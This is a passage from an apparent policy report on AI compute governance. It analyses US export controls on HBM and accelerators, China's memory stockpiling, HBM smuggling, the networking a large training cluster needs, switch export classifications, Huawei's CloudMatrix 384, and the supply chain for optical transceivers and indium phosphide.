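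In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a license requirement for advanced semiconductors going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw an unusually high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system. The rule's summary refers only to "advanced semiconductors", which doesn't make clear whether the license requirement covers loose HBM.

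Another part of the same rule comes closer to a law against compute havens, because it depends on what a data center does. Exporters need a license to send accelerators anywhere in the world if they know the chips will supply significant computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure for chips. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The example site, at 47,000 H100-equivalents, has about sixty times that much. This control expressly excludes HBM. A coalition could replace "companies based in China" with "training runs that the agreement forbids", but an exporter would find it much harder to know what a customer is training than where it is headquartered.

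### Four weeks' notice and 13 million stacks

Chinese companies bought memory before the controls' compliance date. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and others acquired 7 million stacks from Samsung in the month between the announcement and that date, and that Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled 6 million over the nine months when the US government was signaling that controls were coming.

Both figures come from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, according to TechRadar's November 2026 report on memory smuggling. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that China had amassed about 13 million stacks. About 11.4 million of them came directly from Samsung, and about 7 million arrived in the final month. These are an outside firm's estimates, and their repetition elsewhere does not make them more certain. What follows would still hold if the total were wrong by a few million.

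At eight stacks per accelerator, 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, the number AI Frontiers gives, if no stacks are wasted. Elsewhere in the same article, AI Frontiers assumes that only 70% of packaged accelerators work, which would reduce the stockpile's yield to about 1.1 million.

The example site needs 524,288 stacks. Measured against that:

| Purchases | Stacks | Example sites they could equip |
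|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | about 6 million | 11 |
| Between announcement and deadline | about 7 million | 13 |
| Total | about 13 million | 25 |

If the first 6 million stacks arrived evenly over nine months, purchases rose about tenfold once the rule was public. In the final month Chinese buyers took in some 240,000 stacks a day, enough to supply the whole example site in a little over two days. China had large companies with established suppliers. A small haven would struggle to buy so quickly, especially in the present shortage, though it would need only one twenty-fifth as much.

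BIS could legally have avoided the four-week delay, since it made other parts of the same rule binding on December 2. It gave less notice for the November 2026 rule, which took effect three days after filing, although data centers that already served Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a license. Companies and lenders reacted immediately. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, and that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center.

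Chinese companies had been scrambling for overseas capacity even before that rule appeared, so companies can anticipate a rule from the politics even when formal notice is short. They had stockpiled memory, and later rules do not affect stacks already in China, but they could not stockpile rented computing power.

A coalition of governments negotiating a refusal will find it harder to stay quiet than one agency did, and that agency gave nine months of signals. The governments could settle the terms when they draft the agreement, before any haven exists to punish. They would then only have to add a name to a list that already had legal force. But settling the terms in advance would also give every potential haven a reason to stock up early, so the coalition would need to watch for large memory orders from the beginning.

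### What happened to Huawei

The rule seems to have made accelerators scarcer in China, but the stockpile delayed the effect. AI Frontiers expected Chinese manufacturers to make about 7 million stacks' worth of HBM in 2026, so the stockpile equaled nearly two years of that output. Because the stockpile was largely older memory, Huawei's products fell behind in quality before they fell behind in quantity.

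The clearest signs of a shortage date from the autumn of 2026. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory for their accelerators themselves. Huawei reportedly told some that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which both companies are barred from selling to China. The sources are unnamed, but Huawei would have little reason to ask this of customers if it had enough memory of its own.

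Other evidence is harder to interpret. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues says that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, and that SMIC, China's leading logic chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity. If its factories are full, more HBM would not immediately lead to many more accelerators. The price increases that Huawei and other Chinese chip companies introduced in 2026 could be due to the controls or to the worldwide rise in memory prices that year.

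Nobody can observe how many accelerators Huawei would have made without the rule. Most likely, memory hardly limited its output in 2025, while Huawei was drawing on its stockpile, and became a serious constraint in 2026, alongside a shortage of logic capacity. The denial therefore worked about a year or more late. A delay that long could decide whether a coalition succeeds in stopping a data center from opening.

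### Selling the memory inside the processor

While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was keeping HBM sold separately from reaching China, it decided to allow in some accelerators that contain it. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on January 15, 2026, moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 has a processing performance of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second from six stacks of HBM3E.

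One argument supports both selling H200s to China and withholding loose memory, though the two policies may look contradictory. AI Frontiers describes it as a bet that Chinese companies with access to American chips won't want to buy Huawei's weaker ones. Withholding loose memory supports that bet by keeping Huawei's products scarce and slow. The objection is that China wants computing power, which it gets from an H200 as well as from an Ascend. If the purpose is to limit how much AI a country can train, it makes no sense to refuse the memory and sell the complete machine.

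Few of these chips seem likely to arrive. Kok and colleagues report that Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China, even though it received some US licenses. Beijing had urged companies to buy Chinese chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. Those H200s would have contained 3.6 million stacks of HBM3E, equal in number to more than a quarter of the whole stockpile and far more advanced. The Chinese government kept out more modern memory than any US measure is known to have stopped that year.

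A haven has no domestic chip industry to protect, so it would gladly accept such a shipment. The episode is still a warning to a coalition, because the US relaxed its policy on the product the memory was for within about a year of introducing the memory controls. A haven that expects a leading coalition member to change its policy has good reason to wait.

### What is known about smuggling

Under the 2024 rule, memory packaged with a processor takes the processor's classification. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported in November 2026 that smugglers use this to bring in Korean HBM that they could not lawfully export by itself.

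SemiAnalysis had already described a similar trade in April 2025, and a company it named denied breaking any export rules. By September 2025 SemiAnalysis believed this trade had stopped, and AI Frontiers was still relying on that judgment in February 2026. If The Information is right, closing one route did not end the practice for long.

Evidence on the scale is thin. The Information called the full extent unclear, and TechRadar points out that the story depends heavily on anonymous dealers and reports no shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Yet teardowns have found memory from both companies in Huawei's Ascend 910C. These findings are consistent with the companies' statements, since memory can change hands several times after the manufacturer sells it.

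The reported price is more informative. According to Stan, a broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. This is one dealer's account, but on the lawful world market HBM prices fell over the year to the second quarter of 2026. A steep rise in China at roughly the same time suggests that the controls, along with the shrinking stockpile, made memory scarce there in particular. If smugglers were meeting Chinese demand, the price would not have risen so far.

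At $4,000 a stack, memory would cost $32,000 for one eight-stack accelerator and about $2.1 billion for the example site. A wealthy government could pay that. It is unclear whether smugglers could deliver half a million intact stacks, and nothing in the reporting indicates a trade of that size.

### Proposed repairs and the objections to them

The gap for packaged memory may be narrower than the reports suggest. BIS exempted a package from the memory control only if its "dominant function" is processing. If a buyer wants a package almost entirely for its memory, an exporter would have trouble showing that it qualifies. Some of the reported trade may therefore already be illegal, in which case the remedy is enforcement. AI Frontiers proposes that BIS tell chip and packaging companies which orders to treat as suspect and investigate the companies involved in earlier cases. It also supports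 rewards for whistleblowers, as in the proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, and a 60% increase in BIS's budget, to $303 million.

BIS could also rewrite the test to limit memory bandwidth, which its H200 rule already measures for finished accelerators. The limit could apply to any package with fast memory, however weak its processor. But HBM also goes into products unrelated to advanced AI, including some consumer electronics, and BIS deliberately avoided controlling those products. A broad limit would burden their manufacturers with license applications, so it would need an exemption for known products, and smugglers would try to exploit that exemption.

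Allies object mainly to controls on chipmaking tools. In 2024 BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List but left out CXMT, which ended up on a narrower list that only restricts dealings with the US Department of War. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to extensive lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China. Japanese law also lacks the broad power the United States claims to single out a particular foreign customer, so even a willing government in Tokyo might not have been able to copy the American list.

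AI Frontiers recommends adding CXMT to the Entity List and a Dutch ban on servicing the ASML machines that China already has. It also recommends that Washington help Tokyo Electron find other customers and, as a last resort, withdraw Japan's exemption. It favors acting quickly over waiting for all allies to agree, because consultation gives buyers time to stockpile. However, while Washington can coerce a Japanese or Korean company that needs American technology, each use of that power gives the company a reason to reduce its need. An AI agreement would have to last for many years and would depend on allied governments to inspect factories and share information, which they would do more reliably if they had consented to the controls.

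Trade talks with China have also weakened the controls. In November 2025, as part of those talks, BIS suspended for a year a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms. Earlier that year it had considered adding CXMT to the list, but it appears to have shelved the idea for similar reasons.

Companies have mostly objected to disruption and paperwork, and BIS has accommodated some of their objections. A temporary general license, which the 2024 rule set to expire on December 31, 2026, allows HBM to pass through plants in China when the finished AI chips are for use elsewhere. Companies have had more success against worldwide controls. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips under a tiered system covering every country. Four months later, amid protests from industry and US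 partners, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it, according to Morrison Foerster. A license requirement for one named haven would affect far fewer sales than a rule for every country that might become a haven, and would probably meet less resistance.

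## How are accelerators joined into one cluster, and could switches be withheld?

A haven's accelerators come with memory attached, but the haven usually buys much of its network separately. The example site's 65,536 accelerators need switches and cables to train one large model, because they must exchange results at every step. The harm from a refusal to sell switches would depend on how much data the accelerators exchange and how good a network the haven could build without the coalition's products.

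### Why accelerators have to exchange data

Engineers divide a large training run among accelerators in four main ways, and they usually combine several of them.

In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. Each group computes its own corrections to the weights, and the groups must average these corrections before the next step so that the copies stay identical. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation in which every participant contributes a list of numbers and receives the combined list.

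A common method arranges the accelerators in a ring. With four accelerators, each one divides its list into quarters. In each of the first three rounds, every accelerator passes one quarter to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers. Each accelerator then holds the finished total for a different quarter, and three more rounds pass these totals around the ring until all four accelerators have the full result. With n accelerators, each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the length of its list, which is always less than twice the length, however large the ring.

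Tensor parallelism splits a single large multiplication among several accelerators, which must combine their partial results in every layer of the model. Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a run of consecutive layers, and each accelerator passes its output to the next.

Expert parallelism suits "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks called experts. Different accelerators hold different experts, so each token has to travel to the accelerators that hold its experts and back. The V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek has 256 such experts per layer and uses eight for each token. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek spreads the experts over 32 accelerators when the model processes a prompt and over 144 when it generates the answer.

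The four methods put very different loads on a network. Zuo and colleagues describe the traffic between servers as modest for data and pipeline parallelism, whereas tensor and expert parallelism need frequent small exchanges with very little delay. Clusters therefore have both a scale-up and a scale-out network.

### Scale-up and scale-out speeds

Nvidia's scale-up network, NVLink, joins the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack over 5,184 copper cables, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*. The fifth generation of NVLink gives each accelerator 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, counting both directions, and the sixth doubles that to 3.6.

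Scale-out networks use either InfiniBand, a supercomputer networking technology that Nvidia now dominates, or Ethernet, the standard for ordinary computer networks. Manufacturers quote speeds for both in bits per second, counting one direction only. Nvidia's current InfiniBand switches run at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per port. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reports that 800 Gb/s Ethernet switches led sales for AI clusters in the second quarter of 2026, while manufacturers were sending customers samples of 1,600 Gb/s models. In each direction, an 800 Gb/s port carries 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s), while fifth-generation NVLink carries 900 GB/s.

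A haven that bought Nvidia's racks would receive the scale-up network with them, so withholding that network separately makes little sense, as with HBM. Switches for the scale-out network are bought separately.

InfiniBand would be easy to deny because NVIDIA is essentially its only supplier. It also has an advantage for training, since NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches can do part of the addition in an all-reduce, which can cut the traffic almost in half. But a haven can use Ethernet instead, as most large operators do. Ethernet accounted for about two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026). Dell'Oro also reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI are adopting Ethernet.

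### How many switches the example site needs

No switch has 65,536 ports, so designers arrange smaller switches in tiers. A common arrangement is the fat tree, which can let every accelerator send at full speed at once. *Benchmarking Quantum Data Center Architectures* (2026) credits the standard version to Al-Fares and colleagues, and explains that it is appealing because it uses many medium-sized switches instead of a few enormous, expensive ones.

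Take switches with 64 ports and give each accelerator one port. Every switch in the lowest tier connects 32 accelerators below it and uses its other 32 ports for links upward. A pod consists of 32 of these switches and 32 middle-tier switches, and it serves 32 × 32 = 1,024 accelerators. The top tier joins 64 pods. For switches with k ports, *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) gives the general formulas, from which it follows that

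accelerators = k³/4 = 64³/4 = 65,536;

switches = k²/2 + k²/2 + k²/4 = 5k²/4 = 5,120.

With 512-port switches, two tiers are enough. Each lower switch connects 256 accelerators, so the site needs 256 lower switches. Their 65,536 upward links fill 128 upper switches, for a total of 384 switches.

Full bandwidth requires 65,536 links between each pair of neighboring tiers. If only the links between switches are optical, with one transceiver at each end, each tier beyond the first adds 131,072 transceivers. The table also includes an older type of switch with 32 ports.

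| Ports per switch | Tiers | Switches | Links between switches | Transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2 | 384 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| 64 | 3 | 5,120 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| 32 | 4 | 14,336 | 196,608 | 393,216 |

The comparison ignores port speed. A switch chip has a fixed total capacity, which the operator can divide into a few fast ports or many slower ones. NVIDIA's *Validated and Supported Cables and Modules* lists an Ethernet switch, the SN5600, with 64 ports at 800 Gb/s, or 51.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) in total. A newer 102.4 Tb/s chip can provide 512 ports, but only at 200 Gb/s each. To give every accelerator 800 Gb/s, the haven would need four parallel copies of the two-tier network, or 1,536 switches. The number of transceivers would stay at 131,072 if each were an 800 Gb/s module carrying four 200 Gb/s links.

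Other simplifications make the counts too low. Many sites also use fiber between the accelerators and the lowest switches, which would add as many as 131,072 transceivers. The table leaves out spares and the separate networks for storage and management.

Many training runs don't need full bandwidth. If the haven used 64-port switches with half as much capacity above the lowest tier, it would need about 3,100 switches and 131,000 transceivers. Accelerators in different parts of the building would then have to share links when they all sent data at once.

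### Who makes switches and network cards

Besides switches, the site needs about 65,536 network cards to connect the accelerators to the scale-out network. The main suppliers of switch chips also make many of these cards.

| Company | Country | Switch chips | Connection at the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | United States | Tomahawk, up to 102.4 Tb/s | Thor network cards |
| Nvidia | United States | Spectrum (Ethernet), Quantum (InfiniBand) | ConnectX network cards |
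| Marvell | United States | Teralynx, 51.2 Tb/s | Octeon processors for network cards |
| Cisco | United States | Silicon One, up to 102.4 Tb/s | its own server cards |
| Huawei | China | its own chips, for its own switches | network interfaces inside the Ascend accelerator |
| Centec | China | up to 25.6 Tb/s | none of note |

TSMC makes the leading switch chips for all four American companies, so the newest equipment depends on the US and Taiwanese governments. AMD, another American company that is a TSMC customer, also sells cards for AI clusters.

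Published market shares mostly count finished switches, which hides the importance of chip suppliers, especially Broadcom. In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia took 21.5% of revenue from data-center Ethernet switches and the American company Arista 20.7%, according to IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026). In the second quarter, Dell'Oro's ranking for AI clusters alone put the Canadian manufacturer Celestica first, followed by Nvidia, Arista and Cisco. Celestica and Arista build most of their AI switches around Broadcom chips.

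Huawei is the main supplier outside this group. IDC estimates that it has 5.8% of the world market for all Ethernet switches, or $895 million in one quarter. If the example site's 5,120 switches cost $50,000 each, the order would be $256 million, less than a third of Huawei's quarterly switch revenue. Other Chinese brands, such as H3C and Ruijie, have relied heavily on Broadcom chips, so a switch from a Chinese company may still depend on an American supplier.

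### The interconnect threshold of 2022

The United States has already tried to limit AI by restricting how fast chips can exchange data, but it regulated the accelerator's own links, not switches. The chip rule of October 2022 required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip met thresholds for both computing speed and link speed. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) gives the link threshold as 600 GB per second, counting both directions over all the chip's connections except those to memory.

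Restricting links makes technical sense because a fast chip is less useful for a large model if it has to wait for data from other chips. But Nvidia could keep selling to China by making chips that met only one of the two conditions. The A100's NVLink connections ran at exactly 600 GB per second, so Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with 400. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, whose NVLink ran at 900. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with AI chips, lists the H800 at 400 GB per second. Both versions kept the original chips' calculating speed for AI work.

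DeepSeek worked around the slower links when it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. It avoided tensor parallelism and limited the traffic between servers by sending each token to experts on no more than four of them. It also scheduled the work so that accelerators calculated on one batch while they exchanged data for another. The rule had not slowed the scale-out network. Zuo and colleagues report that DeepSeek's servers communicate over InfiniBand at 400 Gb/s.

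The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the link threshold in October 2023, more than a year before V3 appeared. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency explained that some chips below the 2022 limits were nearly as capable of training AI as the restricted ones. Under the new test, a data-center chip is subject to the strictest control if its total processing performance reaches 4,800, or if it reaches 1,600 and the chip's "performance density", which relates performance to chip area, reaches 5.92. Neither condition depends on link speed.

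BIS used density, as it later did in its limit on memory, to stop manufacturers from getting around the rule with more, smaller chips. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, quoted a US official who referred to "chiplet workarounds". BIS had in effect concluded that buyers could connect weak chips well enough to make their combined performance a concern.

In reply to a public comment, BIS wrote that it "retains" the transfer-rate parameter in the revised entry, but the new thresholds in the same document don't include one. The law firm Baker McKenzie also reads the revision as removing interconnect bandwidth as a parameter. A less restrictive entry for chips, 3A991.p, does include a transfer-rate test, and Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* describes that entry as a 2022 addition.

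Five of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would limit hardware bandwidth or latency. These limits are meant to keep chips in monitored facilities from being used for forbidden work, and inspectors could check them there. The comparison has no category for withholding network equipment from an outsider. Experience with the H800 suggests that halving a chip's link bandwidth is not enough and that a useful limit would have to be much lower.

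### How export law classifies a switch

The controls on AI chips largely do not cover ordinary switches. When a commenter asked about components for routers and switches in 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that the controls were not intended for telecommunications equipment. AI servers fall under Category 4 of the US control list, which covers computers. BIS said it would not classify a router or switch in that category. Some routers and switches could fall under Category 5 Part 2, which covers encryption.

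A switch without significant encryption features most likely belongs in class 5A991, for basic telecommunications equipment. Exporters need a license to send goods in this class to a few heavily sanctioned countries, or to specific buyers and uses of concern, but usually not otherwise. For a haven that is not already under sanctions, the class therefore differs little in practice from EAR99, which the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) defines as items that the EAR cover but do not list.

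Many data-center switches can encrypt traffic, and these may fall under 5A002 or, for mass-market products, 5A992. An exception for encryption products lets companies sell most of them widely after some paperwork. The main restriction for a haven is that some high-capacity equipment needs a license if the customer is a government outside a list of partner countries. A state-owned data center could need such a license, but it could instead buy switches without encryption, which a training network inside one guarded building can do without.

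### What a haven could use instead

If the United States, Taiwan and China all belonged to the coalition, it could fairly easily withhold new, top-end switches. Suppliers would also lose little by refusing an order at present, because Dell'Oro expects supply rather than demand to limit the market for at least another one to two years, according to Lightwave.

But the haven could use older switches. Models with 32 ports at 400 Gb/s have been on sale since about 2019, and the four-tier design in the table uses 14,336 of them. If each drew 0.7 kW, they would use about 10 MW, or a tenth of the site's computing load. The haven would also need 50% more transceivers than with 64-port switches and more staff to find faults. A wealthy government could afford these extra costs.

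The loss of training speed depends on the model. Suppose the site trains a model with a trillion weights, divided over 512 accelerators, so that the site holds 128 copies. At two bytes per correction, each accelerator's list is

10¹² × 2 bytes ÷ 512 ≈ 3.9 GB,

and it sends about 7.8 GB in an all-reduce. This takes 0.08 seconds at 800 Gb/s and 0.62 seconds at 100 Gb/s, a speed common in data centers before 2020. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. With 30 million tokens per step, that comes to 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. The example site, at 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, needs about 9.5 seconds for them. Even if no calculation overlapped with the exchange, the old network would lengthen each step by less than 7%.

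A mixture-of-experts model would be slowed more. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. With the same proportion, the calculations in each step would take only about half a second, while the all-reduce would take as long as before. If the two did not overlap, the slow network would more than double the length of the step, and any expert traffic between racks would lengthen it further. The haven could reduce the delay by processing more text in each step, overlapping the all-reduce with calculation or keeping experts close together. Training methods that rarely exchange updates would reduce it much further.

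Second-hand switches would be hard to keep from a haven. IDC's figures imply that customers spent about $3.4 billion on data-center Ethernet ports at 200 and 400 Gb/s in the first quarter of 2026. At an assumed $50,000 per switch, that is around 68,000 switches. Many of these will reach resellers as cloud companies move to faster models. The control list doesn't distinguish a switch for an AI cluster from one for a bank, and a haven could divide its purchases among many brokers.

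A switch also lasts for years, and the operator can buy spares in advance. Some operators avoid depending on a brand by buying "white-box" switches, which contract manufacturers sell without a major brand's software and which can run open-source operating systems. These manufacturers' direct sales to data centers grew more than 150% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* (2026).

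If China stayed outside the coalition, the haven would also have a supplier of new equipment. A useful switch chip doesn't require the latest manufacturing process. Broadcom's 12.8 Tb/s chip of 2017, enough for 32 ports at 400 Gb/s, used a 16-nanometer process, and China's SMIC has produced chips at 14 nanometers since 2019. Switch chips would compete with accelerators for SMIC's more advanced production lines, but the three-tier network needs only one switch for about 13 accelerators.

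Network cards are harder to replace than switches in one respect, because the haven needs many more of them. But older cards work with older switches, and a buyer of Huawei accelerators needs no separate cards for the scale-out network. Zuo and colleagues explain that each half of the Ascend 910C has its own interface to that network.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei has used networking to make up for weaker accelerators. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into one scale-up network, more than five times as many accelerators as Nvidia's NVL72. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimate that an Ascend has about a third of the performance of the Nvidia accelerator it competes with. Together, the 384 Ascends deliver about 300 petaflops (3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*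 puts the NVL72 at 180 petaflops.

The system fills 16 racks, twelve for accelerators and four for switches. Each of its 48 servers contains eight accelerators and seven switch chips. Those seven chips connect to seven separate groups of larger switches, with 16 chips in each group. The scale-up network therefore contains

48 × 7 + 7 × 16 = 448 switch chips,

or more than one for every accelerator. Zuo and colleagues report that accelerators in different servers communicate with less than 3% lower bandwidth than those in the same server, and with less than a microsecond of extra delay. This lets tensor and expert parallelism spread across the whole system.

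In tests with DeepSeek's R1 model, each Ascend produced 1,943 tokens per second, slightly more than the 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for an H800. But most of the paper's authors work for Huawei, and the Ascend figure comes from a controlled test, while DeepSeek's is an average from daily service. The test also involved running a finished model, so it is weak evidence of how well the system trains one. Still, it is good evidence that Huawei can build a large, fast network that works.

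The design's main drawbacks are its power use and its reliance on optical links. Patel and colleagues estimate that a CloudMatrix 384 draws 4.1 times as much power as an NVL72, or about 2.5 times as much for the same amount of calculation. The network spans several racks, so copper cables are too short for most of it, and each system uses 6,912 optical transceivers at 400 Gb/s, or 18 per accelerator. Nvidia announced a comparable system with 256 accelerators in 2022 but never put it into production, because all the optics and the second tier of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

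A haven with cheap electricity might accept those costs. The example site would need 171 CloudMatrix systems. Each draws 560 kW, according to heise online, so together they would draw about 96 MW, close to the site's assumed computing load. Huawei would supply the nearly 77,000 switch chips for the scale-up network as part of the systems, so a refusal by American switch suppliers would hardly affect them.

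The 171 systems would, however, use about 1.2 million transceivers, roughly 4.5 times as many as the three-tier network of 64-port switches, even without counting the links between switches in the scale-out network. A haven that turned to Huawei because it was refused accelerators and switches would therefore depend far more on a supply of optical parts.

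## Who makes the optical transceivers, and whose lever are they?

Chinese companies assemble most of the world's optical transceivers, the modules at each end of a fiber link. The fastest modules contain American signal-processing chips, and their lasers are made using a material that requires a license to export from China. Both countries have tried to use this trade as leverage since 2025, so there is some evidence of how well that works.

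The example site needs about 262,000 modules with 64-port switches, and more than a million if it uses Huawei's CloudMatrix systems.

### Inside a module

An 800G module is about as long as a finger and carries 800 Gb/s in each direction. It usually divides the data among eight lanes of 100 Gb/s. Each pulse of light has one of four brightness levels, which is enough to represent two bits, so every lane sends

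100 billion bits per second ÷ 2 bits per pulse = 50 billion pulses per second,

plus a few percent for error correction. A 1.6T module has eight lanes of 200 Gb/s and needs twice as many pulses.

An outgoing signal first enters a digital signal processor (DSP), which removes the distortion it picked up on the circuit board and restores its timing. A laser supplies steady light, and a modulator varies its brightness to match the signal. At the far end of the fiber, a detector converts the light into a weak current. An amplifier strengthens the current, and another DSP decodes it into bits.

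Manufacturers have two main ways of producing the light. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines a laser and its modulator on one chip of indium phosphide, and each lane needs its own EML. In silicon photonics, a plain indium phosphide laser shines into a silicon chip that holds the modulators. One laser can serve several lanes, so this design uses less indium phosphide. For links of up to about 100 meters, manufacturers can also use lasers made from gallium arsenide.

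| Part | Main suppliers of the fastest types | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| DSP | Broadcom and Marvell (US) | far behind |
| Laser | Lumentum and Coherent (US), Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) | catching up |
| Modulator | the laser companies for EMLs; chip factories such as Tower (Israel) and GlobalFoundries (US) for silicon photonics | weak in silicon photonics manufacturing |
| Detector | mostly the laser companies | stronger in slower types |
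| Assembly | Innolight and Eoptolink (China), Coherent (US) | leads the world |

Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) calls Broadcom and Marvell a duopoly in these DSPs. The Chinese government wants domestic companies to supply 45% of China's most advanced EMLs, those for 200 Gb/s lanes, by 2028. Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, considers the DSP a greater challenge than the EML.

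Assembly is difficult because workers and machines have to align lasers and fibers with extreme precision, remove the heat from a crowded case, and do so millions of times with few rejects. Counterpoint Research compares Innolight's role to that of Foxconn, which assembles phones for Apple. Western companies also have less reason to compete. Optical suppliers outside China generally avoid business with gross margins below 50%, according to *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* in the Chinese trade publication 半导体产业纵横.

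### Why the published market shares differ

Estimates of China's share range from just over half to more than 70%, mainly because they measure different things.

| What the analyst counted | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modules sold | all Chinese | nearly two-thirds |
| Revenue from data-center modules, 2025 | all Chinese | about 60% |
| Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 | all Chinese | about 56% |
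| The same capacity | Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group | about 46% |
| Modules of 800G and faster | Innolight and Eoptolink | over 60% |
| Shipments of 800G and 1.6T modules | all Chinese | over 70% |

The unit and revenue figures come from Counterpoint Research. If both cover the same modules, the average Chinese module sold for about a quarter less than the average module from elsewhere. The capacity estimates come from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company, and exclude factories that companies run only for their own products. They measure what factories could produce, so a company that keeps its factories busier has a larger share of sales than of capacity.

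Caixin Global reports the share of the fastest modules, which matters most for new AI clusters. That share is higher than the share of all modules because Innolight and Eoptolink concentrated on the large American cloud companies. 半导体产业纵横 puts the combined Chinese share at over 70%, which is consistent with Caixin's figure for the two leaders.

None of these numbers reaches the 90% that Fishman gives as typical of a true chokepoint. Caixin reports a forecast of more than 63 million modules for 2026. If companies outside China made only a quarter of them, the example site would need less than 2% of those nearly 16 million modules. American cloud companies are much more vulnerable because they need millions. Analysts cited by Caixin think manufacturers outside China could fill only 20 to 30% of demand if Chinese modules disappeared, and Counterpoint doubts that Western companies could replace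 the lost volume within 12 to 24 months.

The dependence is mutual. Innolight earned 61.7% of its first-quarter 2026 revenue in the United States, according to The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*, and Eoptolink earns 96% of its revenue from exports. Chinese cloud companies can't replace these foreign customers soon, because the shortage of advanced accelerators in China keeps many of their clusters on slower 100G and 400G modules.

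### Factories in Thailand and Malaysia

Innolight and other leading Chinese manufacturers have been expanding in Thailand and Malaysia since 2024 to protect their American sales from tariffs and import restrictions. 半导体产业纵横 reports that by 2025 their factories outside China could meet US demand on their own. Counterpoint says high-volume automated lines in Thailand often handle final assembly, alignment and testing of modules for American customers.

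These factories give more governments influence over the supply of transceivers. Thailand could block an export from a factory on its soil, and Beijing could pressure the parent company. But Thailand and Malaysia would add little to a coalition that lacked China, because Innolight could fill the haven's order from a Chinese factory.

Companies can also change their ownership structure. In 2026 the Singapore subsidiary of TFC, a Chinese supplier of optical parts, took 35% of a new joint venture in Singapore to sell modules everywhere except mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. A coalition that identified suppliers only by invoice address would miss such ties to Chinese companies.

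### What happened when China licensed indium phosphide

A laser's supply chain begins with indium, a by-product of zinc refining. One company combines it with phosphorus to grow a crystal, which it slices into wafers called substrates. The same company or another grows thin layers on each substrate, and a laser manufacturer then cuts the finished wafer into thousands of chips. China produced 70% of the world's indium in 2024, according to US Geological Survey figures cited in *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026).

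In February 2025 China began requiring licenses to export indium phosphide. The rule, Announcement No. 10, also covers production technology and two compounds, trimethylindium and triethylindium (Zhou 2026, *The Material Crunch*). Manufacturers use these compounds to grow layers on a substrate, so a company that buys Japanese substrates may still depend on Chinese export licenses for the compounds.

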